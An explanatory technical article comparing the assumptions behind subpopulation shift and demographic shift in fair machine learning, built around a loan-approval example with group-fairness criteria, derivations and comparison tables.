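# Subpopulation shift and demographic shift: what each assumes about fairness when the data change

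## What can change between training and use, and how is fairness measured?

In machine learning, subpopulation shift and demographic shift both refer to a change in the make-up of a population. A developer trains a model on data about one set of people, and an organisation then uses it on another set in which some groups are more common and others less so. A model that treats the groups equally well in the first population, by the developer's chosen measure, may not do so in the second. The two terms belong to separate lines of research on fairness. Both make the problem manageable by assuming that something within each group stays the same, but they differ on what that is.

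### A lender and its applicants

A lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. For each applicant, it records the features $X$ (credit history, income, outstanding debts) and the protected group $A$, such as gender or race, which someone may later use to compare how the lender treats people. The label $Y$ is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. A model $h$ turns the features into a prediction $\hat Y = h(X)$, and the lender approves everyone with $\hat Y = 1$.

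Which outcome is coded as 1 is a convention, and it confuses people. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning, warns that work on default prediction commonly codes default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a label that records default in its loan example. For the lender in this report, a positive is a repayment, so a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid.

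A joint distribution $P(X, A, Y)$ describes the whole population of applicants. It works like a table with one row for every combination of features, group and label, where each row has a weight and the weights add up to 1. Adding up the weights for each group gives a marginal distribution, $P(A)$, which is the group mix. Keeping only one group's rows and rescaling their weights to add up to 1 gives a conditional distribution, $P(X, Y \mid A=a)$, which describes the members of that group but not how many there are. The source distribution $P_s$ is the table behind the training data, and the target distribution $P_t$ is the table for the people the lender will assess.

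A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each mistake. The simplest, zero-one loss, charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A model's risk is its expected loss, and its group risk is the expected loss among the members of one group:

$$R_a(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a].$$

Maity and colleagues call the list of group risks the model's risk profile. The overall risk is a weighted average of the entries in that list, with the group mix as the weights:

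$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)] = \sum_a P(A=a)\,R_a(h).$$

Training searches a set of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$, such as every logistic regression on the lender's features, for the one with the lowest overall risk on the source data. A group that makes up a fifth of the applicants gets a fifth of the weight in that search. According to Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, this weighting is why ordinary training tends to serve the majority better.

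### Five ways to compare groups

Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants and its model produces the following results (the numbers are invented).

| | Larger group ($A=1$) | Smaller group ($A=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Repayers, and how many the lender approves | 600, of whom 540 | 100, of whom 90 |
| Defaulters, and how many the lender approves | 200, of whom 40 | 100, of whom 20 |
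| Group risk (zero-one loss) | 12.5% | 15% |
| Approval rate | 72.5% | 55% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 93.1% | 81.8% |

The common fairness criteria each pick one or two of the last five rows and ask for equality across them.

**Risk parity** asks for equal group risks:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a'] \quad\text{for all } a, a'.$$

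Risk parity prevents one group from having a higher average loss than another. Maity and colleagues interpret the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of facial recognition as an implicit use of risk parity. The institute compared error rates and found that systems misidentified black people 5 to 10 times as often as white people. Risk parity does not distinguish between kinds of error. A lender could wrongly refuse a tenth of one group and wrongly approve a tenth of the other and still satisfy it. Conditional risk parity addresses this by comparing the groups' risks separately at each value of another variable $V$. If $V$ is the label and the loss is zero-one, conditional risk parity is equivalent to equalized odds, defined below.

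**Demographic parity** asks for equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a').$$

Demographic parity protects each group's access to loans, regardless of its members' repayment record. A looser version requires only that the lower approval rate be at least 80% of the higher, a threshold some authors connect to a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. The lender's ratio of 55 to 72.5 is about 76%, which fails even the looser version. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

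Their own proposal conditions on the outcome. **Equality of opportunity** asks for equal true positive rates,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a, Y=1) = P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a', Y=1),$$

and so protects people who would repay from a higher chance of refusal in one group than in another. **Equalized odds** extends the demand to defaulters:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a', Y=y) \quad\text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

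It protects both repayers and defaulters from treatment that depends on their group. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. But it requires the label to be a trustworthy record of who deserved the loan, and *Classification* points out that many real labels reflect earlier injustice.

**Predictive parity** turns the conditioning round:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, A=a) = P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, A=a').$$

It protects the meaning of an approval, which should signal the same chance of repayment in every group.

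Exact equality between groups almost never occurs in finite data, so practitioners allow a tolerance. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) defines demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds as gaps of at most $\epsilon$ between groups.

The lender's model satisfies equalized odds perfectly and fails risk parity, demographic parity and predictive parity. The cause is prevalence, the share of a group whose true label is positive: 75% of the larger group repays and 50% of the smaller. For predictive parity the conflict follows from a short calculation. Write $p$ for a group's prevalence, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the share of its approved applicants who repay. Approved repayers make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group and approved defaulters $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$.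 The ratio of the second to the first must equal $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, made well known:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups share a PPV but differ in $p$, they cannot also share both error rates, except when the model never approves a defaulter. Chouldechova applied this result to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In her data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score roughly satisfied predictive parity at the proposed cutoffs for "high risk", so its error rates had to differ between the groups. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to receive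 a high-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend.

Each of these criteria depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group, a property Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious". Fairness in this sense therefore depends on both the model and the population. Some differences between $P_s$ and $P_t$ can make the lender's model violate a criterion it previously satisfied, even if the lender hasn't changed the model.

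### Where the two populations can differ

The joint distribution splits into two factors, the group mix and what each group is like:

$$P(X,A,Y) = P(A)\cdot P(X,Y\mid A).$$

The second factor splits further, in either of two ways:

$$P(X,Y\mid A) = P(X\mid A)\,P(Y\mid X,A) = P(Y\mid A)\,P(X\mid Y,A).$$

Most named shifts are changes in one of these pieces. The first four rows below follow the definitions of Barrainkua and colleagues, and the last comes from another survey, *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024).

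| Shift | What changes | What the definition keeps fixed | In lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | $P(A)$ | not stated | The smaller group grows from 20% to 50% of applicants |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | Incomes fall, but people with a given file repay as often as before |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y,A)$ | Defaults rise, but repayers and defaulters each look as they did |
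| Concept shift | a conditional, originally $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | a marginal, such as $P(X,A)$ | The same files arrive, but each now carries a higher risk of default |
| Dependence shift | $P(Y\mid A)$, or $P(A\mid Y)$ | $P(A)$, or $P(Y)$ respectively | One group's repayment rate falls while the group mix holds steady |

Demographic shift changes the first factor, the group mix. With that mix held steady, the other shifts change the second factor. Covariate shift changes $P(X\mid A)$, label shift and the first form of dependence shift change $P(Y\mid A)$, and concept shift changes $P(Y\mid X,A)$. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) adds label shift within each group, where prevalence changes by a different amount in each. Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most shifts in practice combine several of these types.

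The definitions also overlap more than the table suggests, so telling the shifts apart requires stating what stays fixed. If the lender's smaller group grows from 20% to 50% of applicants while nothing changes inside either group, the overall share of repayers falls from 70% to 62.5%. This is label shift, because $P(Y)$ has changed while $P(X\mid Y,A)$ has not. If the groups also differ in income, it is covariate shift too, because $P(X)$ has changed while $P(Y\mid X,A)$ has not. It can even meet the definition of concept shift in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, which requires a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, without the group. For example, if a credit file is equally common in both groups, and applicants who have it repay 80% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, the repayment rate across all applicants with that file drops from 76% to 70%. A lender that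 does not look at $A$ would see the same file become riskier, though neither group's behaviour had changed.

### Where the two names come from, and how loosely people use them

The term "demographic shift" comes from *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, by Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022). They studied how to train algorithms that limit the probability of unfair behaviour, and what happens to that limit when some groups become more or less common after training. Their framework restricts what else may change, but the surveys that adopted the term mostly dropped this restriction. Barrainkua and colleagues state what must stay fixed under covariate shift and label shift, but for demographic shift they require only that $P_s(A) \neq P_t(A)$. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* credits Giguere and colleagues but also gives only this condition, with an example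 in which one group is missing from the source entirely. Under that definition, a lender whose group mix and repayment patterns have both changed has undergone a demographic shift, so the definition alone supports almost no conclusion about whether the lender's model is still fair.

The term "subpopulation shift" came to fairness research from benchmarks that test how models cope with unfamiliar data, and two of the best known use it differently. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses it for subpopulations that are entirely absent from training. For example, a model learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians. In most of the tests, the accuracy of standard models dropped by more than 30%, while human annotators lost little. A footnote mentions a milder version in which the same subpopulations appear in both sets at different frequencies. *WILDS*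 (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for this milder version. It writes the source as a mixture of domains, $P_s = \sum_d q_d^{s} P_d$, and the target as $P_t = \sum_d q_d^{t} P_d$, with the same $P_d$ in both but new weights, and every domain in the target also appears in the source. It calls the Dalmatian problem "domain generalization". Maity and colleagues cite both benchmarks for the term, but their setting is much closer to *WILDS*, since comparing a group's risk on source and target requires some members of the group in each.

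Other machine learning research uses the term more broadly. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply it to spurious correlations (an attribute that tracks the label in the source but not in the target), attribute imbalance, class imbalance, and attributes that never appear in training. The term can cover all four because they may define a subpopulation by attribute and label jointly. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background, land or water. The largest combination supplies 73% of the 4,795 training images and the smallest 1.2%, so a model can do well by using the background to predict the label. Changing the proportions of such combinations changes $P(Y\mid A)$, which is part of the second factor. For the lender, this would be like having records that are missing repayers from the smaller group,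 which is a different problem from having too few applicants from that group. The difference matters in practice. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that the algorithms improved results under some of the four types of shift but not others.

Liu and colleagues use another name, "group selection bias", for changed group proportions. Their definition treats groups as regions of the feature space. Unlike a pure change in group mix, it lets the features change inside a group but requires $P(Y\mid X)$ to stay fixed. That requirement rules out the credit file above, whose repayment rate fell from 76% to 70%. The use of older terms also varies. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) applies "covariate shift" and "label shift" to differences between groups within a single population,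 which need not involve a source or target.

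## What does each framework assume, and does one assumption imply the other?

Both frameworks state a formal condition that must hold within each group, whereas the surveys' definitions are looser. Maity and colleagues' condition is on the losses of the models a developer might train, while Giguere and colleagues' is on the data.

### Equal losses

For Maity and colleagues, a subpopulation shift is a change from source to target under which

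$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a] = \mathbb{E}_s[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a] \quad\text{for all } a \text{ and all } h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

This loss-equality assumption means that every candidate model has the same risk profile on both populations. It doesn't limit how much the group mix can change. The lender's model has a risk of 12.5% on the larger group and 15% on the smaller one, and under loss equality these stay the same however many applicants come from the smaller group. Its overall risk is 13% when the smaller group supplies 20% of applicants and 13.75% when it supplies 50%. The lender can calculate the second figure without seeing any target applicants.

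The condition covers every candidate model because a lender doesn't know before training which models it will get. To tell whether a fairness constraint will help, the lender has to compare the model trained with the constraint to the one trained without it.

Maity and colleagues argue that anyone who enforces risk parity already relies on loss equality, because otherwise parity in training may not carry over and enforcing it would be "pointless". That is a little too strong, because loss equality is sufficient for parity to carry over but not necessary. For example, if a recession raises both groups' risks by three points, loss equality fails but risk parity still holds.

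Sometimes the source also misrepresents the people inside a group, and the assumption above is then too much to ask. Maity and colleagues therefore give a conditional version, which adds a "discriminative attribute" $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a, V=v] = \mathbb{E}_s[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a, V=v] \quad\text{for all } a, v \text{ and all } h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

The risk profile now has one entry for each combination of $A$ and $V$. If $V$ is the same for everyone, the condition reduces to the unconditional one.

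Their main example is under-representation bias, in which the training data are missing positive cases from a disadvantaged group. They describe a process that draws people from the target population and then discards some of the positives with $A=0$, at random. (Their text makes $\beta$ the probability of discarding such a record, while their formula makes it the probability of keeping one. Nothing else in the example depends on which is right.)

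In this example, the target is the lender's 1,000 applicants, and the source is an archive that has lost half of the smaller group's repayers. The archive holds 50 of that group's 100 repayers and all 100 of its defaulters. The model approves 45 of the 50 repayers and 20 of the 100 defaulters, so its error rates are still 10% for repayers and 20% for defaulters. But its group risk is 16.7% (25 out of 150) in the archive and 15% among the applicants. The difference is much larger for a model that refuses everyone, whose group risk is 33.3% in the archive and 50% among the applicants. Unconditional loss equality therefore fails, but the conditional version holds if $V$ is the label, because the repayers left in the archive are still typical of repayers in the group.

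The label works as $V$ in this example because the chance of losing a record depended only on group and label. More generally, if the source is a filtered copy of the target and the filter depends only on $A$ and $V$, then among people with the same $A$ and $V$, everything else has the same distribution in both. With the label as $V$, an archive that mostly lost low-income repayers would not meet this condition, because its remaining repayers would be richer on average than those in the target.

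Mislabelling positives is different from discarding them, though both leave too few on record. Suppose the archive keeps all 200 people but wrongly lists half of the repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters. The archive now lists 150 defaulters, and the model approves 65 of them: the 20 real defaulters it always approved, plus 45 of the 50 mislabelled repayers. The measured false positive rate is 43.3% instead of 20%, and conditioning on the label no longer helps. Maity and colleagues suggest that implicit bias in human judgements can over-represent negative examples from disadvantaged groups. Whether their assumption covers this bias depends on whether the judges kept positive cases out of the data or recorded them as negative.

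In this framework, the same $V$ appears in the assumption about the shift and in the fairness criterion, conditional risk parity, so choosing $V$ for one fixes it for the other. A lender that conditions on the label because its archive is missing repayers is also choosing a criterion close to equalized odds. $V$ also has to be an attribute of the person, not of the prediction. Maity and colleagues exclude calibration for this reason, and the same requirement rules out predictive parity, which conditions on $\hat Y$.

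### Equal distributions

In the framework above, $A$ is both the variable whose proportions change and the variable used to compare how the model treats different groups. Giguere and colleagues assign these roles to a shifting attribute $T$ and a fairness attribute $S$, which may be the same. In their experiments on the Adult dataset, which contains records from the 1994 US census, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. $S$ is race and $T$ is sex, so the model has to treat black and white people alike while the proportion of men and women changes.

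They state two conditions. The proportion of at least one value of $T$ changes,

$$P_t(T=k) \neq P_s(T=k) \quad\text{for some } k,$$

and within each value of $T$ nothing changes:

$$P_t(X,Y,S\mid T=k) = P_s(X,Y,S\mid T=k) \quad\text{for all } k.$$

The inequality only means that a shift has occurred. If it failed while the equality held, source and target would be identical. The equality is the substantive condition. It is the distribution-equality assumption, and it involves no model or loss function.

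An appendix to the paper shows how to build a shifted population by reweighting the records in a dataset. Records with the same value of $T$ keep their weights relative to one another, and the total weight for each value of $T$ is set to its new share. If the lender's smaller group grows from 20% to 50% of applicants, each of its records counts 2.5 times as much as before, and each record from the larger group counts 0.625 times as much. The method needs at least one record for every value of $T$, because reweighting cannot add a group that the dataset lacks.

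If $q_k$ is the new proportion of people with $T=k$, the target distribution is

$$P_t(X,Y,S,T=k) = q_k\,P_s(X,Y,S\mid T=k).$$

So a user who knows the source distribution and the new group proportions knows the whole target distribution without any target data. Loss equality gives much less information. Combined with the new proportions, it gives each candidate model's overall risk, but not how many applicants the model will approve.

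Users seldom know the new proportions exactly, so Giguere and colleagues let them state either an exact proportion or an interval for each value of $T$. Their Adult experiments use both. One sex makes up 32.4% of the source. Its share falls to 15% in the experiment with a known shift, and may lie anywhere between 16.2% and 66.1% in the experiment with an unknown shift. A guarantee for that interval would not have covered the known shift, because 15% is just below it. Their training algorithm, Shifty, is designed to handle the worst mix that the intervals allow. They warn that its guarantee may fail if the distributions within $T$ change or if the user's proportions are wrong.

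### If the protected group is also the attribute that shifts

When $T$ and $A$ are the same variable, the two assumptions apply to the same groups and can be compared directly. Maity and colleagues make part of this comparison when they call their condition "(slightly) less restrictive" than the usual one, which fixes the full distribution of $X$ and $Y$ in each group. The rest of the comparison is derived here from the definitions, and neither paper presents it as a result.

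Distribution equality implies loss equality. The group risk is a sum over all combinations of features and label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a] = \sum_{x,y}\ell(h(x),y)\,P(X=x,Y=y\mid A=a),$$

and if the probabilities on the right are the same on source and target, so is the sum. This holds for every model and every loss function, including models that the developer never considered.

The converse is false, even when every possible classifier is a candidate. An example with one group and one feature shows this. Let $X=1$ for applicants with savings and $X=2$ for applicants without savings.

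| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, repays | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No savings, repays | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Savings, defaults | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No savings, defaults | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All four entries differ between the columns. Only four classifiers exist, since a classifier can do no more than approve or refuse at each value of $X$. Their zero-one risks are:

| Classifier | Risk on source | Risk on target |
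|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Approve if $X=1$ | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Approve if $X=2$ | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |

Loss equality holds exactly, yet the rule "approve if $X=1$" approves 50% of the group on the source and 70% on the target. Its true positive rate rises from 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and its false positive rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The lender would refuse fewer good applicants and approve more bad ones, and these two changes cancel out in the risk.

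Among applicants with savings, the target has 0.1 more repayers and 0.1 more defaulters. Whatever a classifier decides about these applicants, it is wrong about one of the two additions, so its risk rises by 0.1. Among applicants without savings, the target has 0.1 fewer of each, so the risk falls by 0.1 and the two changes cancel.

The argument extends to any number of feature values. Within one group, write $m_1(x)$ for the share of people who have features $x$ and repay, and $m_0(x)$ for the share who have features $x$ and default. The zero-one risk of a classifier is

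$$R(h) = \sum_x m_1(x) - \sum_{x:\,h(x)=1}\big(m_1(x)-m_0(x)\big).$$

The classifier that refuses everyone has an empty second sum, so its risk is the group's prevalence, and loss equality therefore keeps the prevalence fixed. Comparing this classifier with the one that approves only people with features $x$ shows that the difference $m_1(x)-m_0(x)$ must also stay fixed. Loss equality requires nothing else, so a shift can change $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$ by the same amount at any $x$, as long as these changes sum to zero over all $x$ and no share falls below zero.

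The size of Maity and colleagues' "slightly" depends on how accurate the model is. A group's approval rate equals its prevalence, plus the share of its members wrongly approved, minus the share wrongly refused. Those two shares add up to the group risk. If the prevalence $p$ and the risk $r$ stay fixed, the approval rate must lie between $p-r$ and $p+r$. The lender's smaller group has a prevalence of 50% and a risk of 15%, so its approval rate, now 55%, could range from 35% to 65%. For a model with a risk of 1%, the range would be two percentage points wide, and the difference between the two assumptions would hardly matter for approvals.

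The choice of loss function matters as well. Suppose that models output a repayment probability and pay the squared error. A model that gives 1 to applicants with savings and 0.5 to everyone else has a risk of 0.325 on the source above and 0.375 on the target, so loss equality fails. Indeed, if every scoring function is a candidate, squared error makes loss equality as strong as distribution equality. At each $x$, a score of $c$ contributes

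$$\big(m_1(x)+m_0(x)\big)c^2 - 2m_1(x)\,c + m_1(x)$$

to the risk. Varying $c$ at one $x$ while holding the other scores still reveals both coefficients, and with them $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$. But Maity and colleagues define their loss on pairs of labels, which rules out a prediction of 0.5, so in their classification setting the gap remains.

A narrower set of candidates makes loss equality even weaker. If the lender's only candidates were "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", the assumption would fix only each group's prevalence. If no candidate uses the applicant's postcode, people can move house in any pattern without affecting whether the assumption holds.

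Research on changing distributions already has a measure for this kind of equality. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, define the discrepancy between two distributions $D$ and $D'$ as the largest difference in expected loss over all candidate models:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{Y}}(D,D') = \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{D'}[\ell(h(X),Y)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell(h(X),Y)]\big|.$$

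Loss equality amounts to a discrepancy of zero within every group. Mohri and Muñoz Medina preferred discrepancy to the older $L_1$ distance, which sums the absolute differences between the probabilities. They objected that the $L_1$ distance can be large even when learning is easy, and that it ignores both the loss and the candidate models. In the savings example, the $L_1$ distance is 0.4 and the discrepancy is zero. They note that a closely related discrepancy, which compares candidates' predictions with each other instead of with the true label, can also be zero for two different distributions. For some rich sets of candidates, though, such as those built on Gaussian kernels, this version is zero only when the distributions match.

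Their definition also allows loss equality to be relaxed. If the discrepancy within each group is at most 0.02, no candidate's group risk changes by more than two percentage points, and the gap between two groups changes by at most four. That may be enough for a lender that cares only about risk parity, but it would not be enough for one that cares about approval rates, which can change a lot even when the discrepancy is zero.

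### Conditioning on the label

The savings example violates the conditional version of loss equality because, among repayers, the risk of "approve if $X=1$" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Setting $V=Y$ therefore changes what the assumption holds constant. With zero-one loss and all classifiers as candidates, this change can be described exactly.

Among people in group $a$ who repay, a classifier errs only by refusing. Take any set $B$ of feature values and the classifier that refuses exactly the people in $B$. Its risk among these repayers is $P(X\in B\mid A=a,Y=1)$. Conditional loss equality makes this the same on source and target for every $B$, and two distributions that agree on every set are the same distribution. Among defaulters the same argument works with the classifier that approves exactly the people in $B$. Hence

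$$P_t(X\mid A=a,Y=y) = P_s(X\mid A=a,Y=y)\quad\text{for all } a,y.$$

Conversely, this equation directly implies conditional loss equality, because the risk among people with a given group and label depends only on the distribution of their features. Neither statement involves $P(Y\mid A)$, so each group's prevalence can change freely, as can the group mix.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* starts from this condition, which can be stated without reference to losses or candidate models. According to the paper, the condition is most plausible when people's baseline risk or exposure changes but the relation between features and outcomes does not. For the lender, an example might be a factory closure that causes some members of one group who used to repay their loans to default. The condition requires these new defaulters to have features like those of earlier defaulters.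 It fails if they still have the clean credit files of people who always paid until the factory closed.

The version of the assumption that conditions on the label neither implies the unconditional version nor follows from it. The archive with missing repayers satisfies only the conditional version, and the savings example satisfies only the unconditional one. The conditional version fixes what repayers and defaulters look like in each group, and the unconditional one fixes how many there are of each. Together these determine $P(X,Y\mid A)$, so a shift that satisfies both versions, again with zero-one loss and all classifiers, satisfies distribution equality for $T=A$.

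Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, needed to separate the same two factors. They study how a model's predictions respond when group proportions change. One change alters the overall group mix and keeps $P(X,Y\mid A)$ fixed. Another alters the group mix among positives only, keeping $P(X\mid Y,A)$ and the overall share of positives fixed but letting $P(Y\mid A)$ vary. They explain that fixing $P(Y\mid A)$ as well could make this second change impossible. In the lender's case, if 75% of the larger group, 50% of the smaller group and 70% of all applicants repay, the larger group must make up exactly 80% of applicants. The smaller group's share of repayers is then fixed at one in seven.

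Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, cite Maity and colleagues for the setting they call subpopulation shift, but they explicitly assume equality of $P(X,Y\mid A)$. This is distribution equality with $T=A$, the demographic shift framework's assumption. They also assume that the user knows the target group mix, for example from a census or a policy. Their results do not automatically apply to a population that satisfies only loss equality.

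### If a different attribute shifts

Distribution equality has been the stronger assumption so far, but this depends on $T$ and $A$ being the same variable. When they differ, a demographic shift can violate loss equality across the groups defined by $A$, as another short derivation shows.

Let fairness be a matter of the protected group, so that $S=A$, and let $T$ record whether an applicant lives in a town or in the countryside. Distribution equality fixes what each protected group is like in each place. But the group as a whole is a mixture of its town and country members:

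$$P_t(X,Y\mid A=a) = \sum_k P_s(X,Y\mid A=a,T=k)\,P_t(T=k\mid A=a).$$

The weights in this mixture depend on the proportions of $T$, which are what the shift changes. Suppose that half of each group lives in towns on the source and 80% of each group does on the target, and that a model has these risks:

| | Risk in towns | Risk in the countryside | Group risk on source | Group risk on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
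| $A=1$ | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $A=0$ | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% |

The model satisfies risk parity on the source, but the gap is six points on the target. The group mix $P(A)$ has not changed, because both groups moved to the towns at the same rate, so a lender that monitored only each protected group's share of applicants would see no shift. Loss equality fails for $A=0$, while distribution equality holds throughout.

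The loss would remain equal across the groups in $A$ if place made no difference once the group is known, that is, if $(X,Y)$ were independent of $T$ given $A$. It would also remain equal if the proportion of town-dwellers within each protected group did not change. Demographic shift assumes neither condition.

The conditional version with $V=T$ does hold in general. Distribution equality fixes $P(X,Y\mid A,T)$, and therefore every model's risk for each combination of protected group and place. The model above keeps its risks of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%. But the matching fairness criterion is then conditional risk parity given $T$, which requires the groups to have equal risks in towns and equal risks in the countryside, and the model fails this on both source and target. The lender cannot derive a guarantee about the groups as a whole without knowing how many members of each group live in each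 place. In Giguere and colleagues' framework, this information comes from $P(A\mid T)$, which the source shows and the assumption also fixes, and from the new proportions of $T$, which the user states.

The relation can also run in the other direction. The two formal conditions don't require $T$ to be demographic in the everyday sense. If $T$ is the label, they describe label shift. If $T$ is the combination of protected group and label, distribution equality becomes equality of $P(X\mid A,Y)$, the condition that Maity and colleagues' conditional version gives for $V=Y$. Giguere and colleagues describe the assumptions of label shift and prior probability shift as contrary to their own, which is right when $T$ is race or sex. The obstacle to a broader choice of $T$ is practical, because the user would have to state the target proportion of every combination of group and label. That would require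 at least a range for each group's repayment rate before anyone in the target population has repaid a loan.

### Demographic shift and covariate shift

Giguere and colleagues regard covariate shift, which here keeps $P(Y\mid X,S)$ fixed, as the closest relative of their problem. They note that a demographic shift is a form of covariate shift if, in addition, the label is independent of $T$ given $X$ and $S$. The reason is again a mixture:

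$$P_t(Y\mid X,S) = \sum_k P_s(Y\mid X,S,T=k)\,P_t(T=k\mid X,S).$$

Distribution equality fixes the first factor in each term, and the shift changes the second, which is the weight. Under the independence condition, the first factor is the same for every $k$, so changing the weights does not affect the sum.

Without that condition, a change in the mix of subpopulations can change $P(Y\mid X,S)$, just as a change in the group mix altered the repayment rate among people with the same credit file when the lender ignored $A$. Here the rate can change even within one protected group. If people with the same file repay more often in towns than in the countryside, and the share living in towns rises, their overall repayment rate rises too. A method that assumes covariate shift would then use the wrong repayment rate.

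The independence condition is also necessary when $T$ has two values, at every combination of $X$ and $S$ that occurs with both. Any change in the proportions of $T$ changes the weights at such a combination, so if the two rates differ, their weighted average changes too. When $T$ has three or more values, the changes can cancel in a particular shift, but not in every shift that the user might have to allow for. The condition holds automatically when $T$ and $S$ are the same variable, because $T$ then adds no information to $S$. This is why growth in the lender's smaller group could also count as covariate shift.

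The condition concerns a single population, so a developer can check it on the source data if enough records include $T$. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses the same kind of independence to define covariate shift between groups. It contrasts this with outcome shift, where an unobserved factor affects the outcome and is distributed differently across groups. For the lender, an example would be steadier employers in the towns, which no credit file records. Adding job security to the file might restore the independence.

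Covariate shift is not always a demographic shift either. If everyone's income falls while people with a given file repay at the same rate as before, $P(X\mid T)$ changes and distribution equality fails. Loss equality also doesn't require $P(Y\mid X,A)$ to stay fixed. In the savings example, the repayment rate falls from 60% to 57% among applicants with savings and from 40% to 33% among the rest, but every classifier's risk stays the same.

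The table below takes $S=A$ in the demographic-shift framework and the label as $V$ in the conditional version of loss equality.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | What may change | For which models | What the user must know about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss equality | Each group's risk | The group mix, and anything inside a group that leaves every candidate's risk the same | The candidates in $\mathcal{H}$, under the chosen loss | Nothing, for group risks; the group mix, for overall risk |
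| Loss equality given $Y$ | The risk for each combination of group and label; with zero-one loss and all classifiers, $P(X\mid A,Y)$ | The group mix and each group's prevalence | The candidates in $\mathcal{H}$, under the chosen loss | Nothing, for risks given group and label; the proportions of those combinations, for overall risk |
| Distribution equality, $T=A$ | $P(X,Y\mid A)$ | The group mix only | All models, under any loss | Nothing, for group risks; the group mix, exactly or as intervals, for anything that averages over groups |
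| Distribution equality, $T\neq A$ | $P(X,Y,A\mid T)$ | The proportions of $T$, and through them the group mix and the make-up of each group | All models, under any loss | The proportions of $T$, exactly or as intervals |
| Covariate shift | $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | $P(X,A)$ | All models, under any loss | The new distribution of $X$ and $A$, usually from unlabelled target data |

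## Which fairness measures change when the population changes but the model does not?

Suppose the lender does not retrain its model when the applicants change. Whether a fairness measure changes then depends on which part of $P(X,A,Y)$ it uses and which part the shift alters.

### A change in the group mix alone

If the smaller group grows from 20% to 50% of applicants while nothing changes inside either group, the result is a demographic shift in which the shifting attribute and the fairness attribute are the same ($T=S$). A group's approval rate, error rates and PPV all depend on the joint distribution of features, label and prediction among its members. That distribution stays the same because the model and $P(X,Y\mid A)$ do. A model that satisfied risk parity, demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity before the shift therefore still satisfies it afterward. Violations persist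 too, so the lender's approval rates remain 17.5 points apart.

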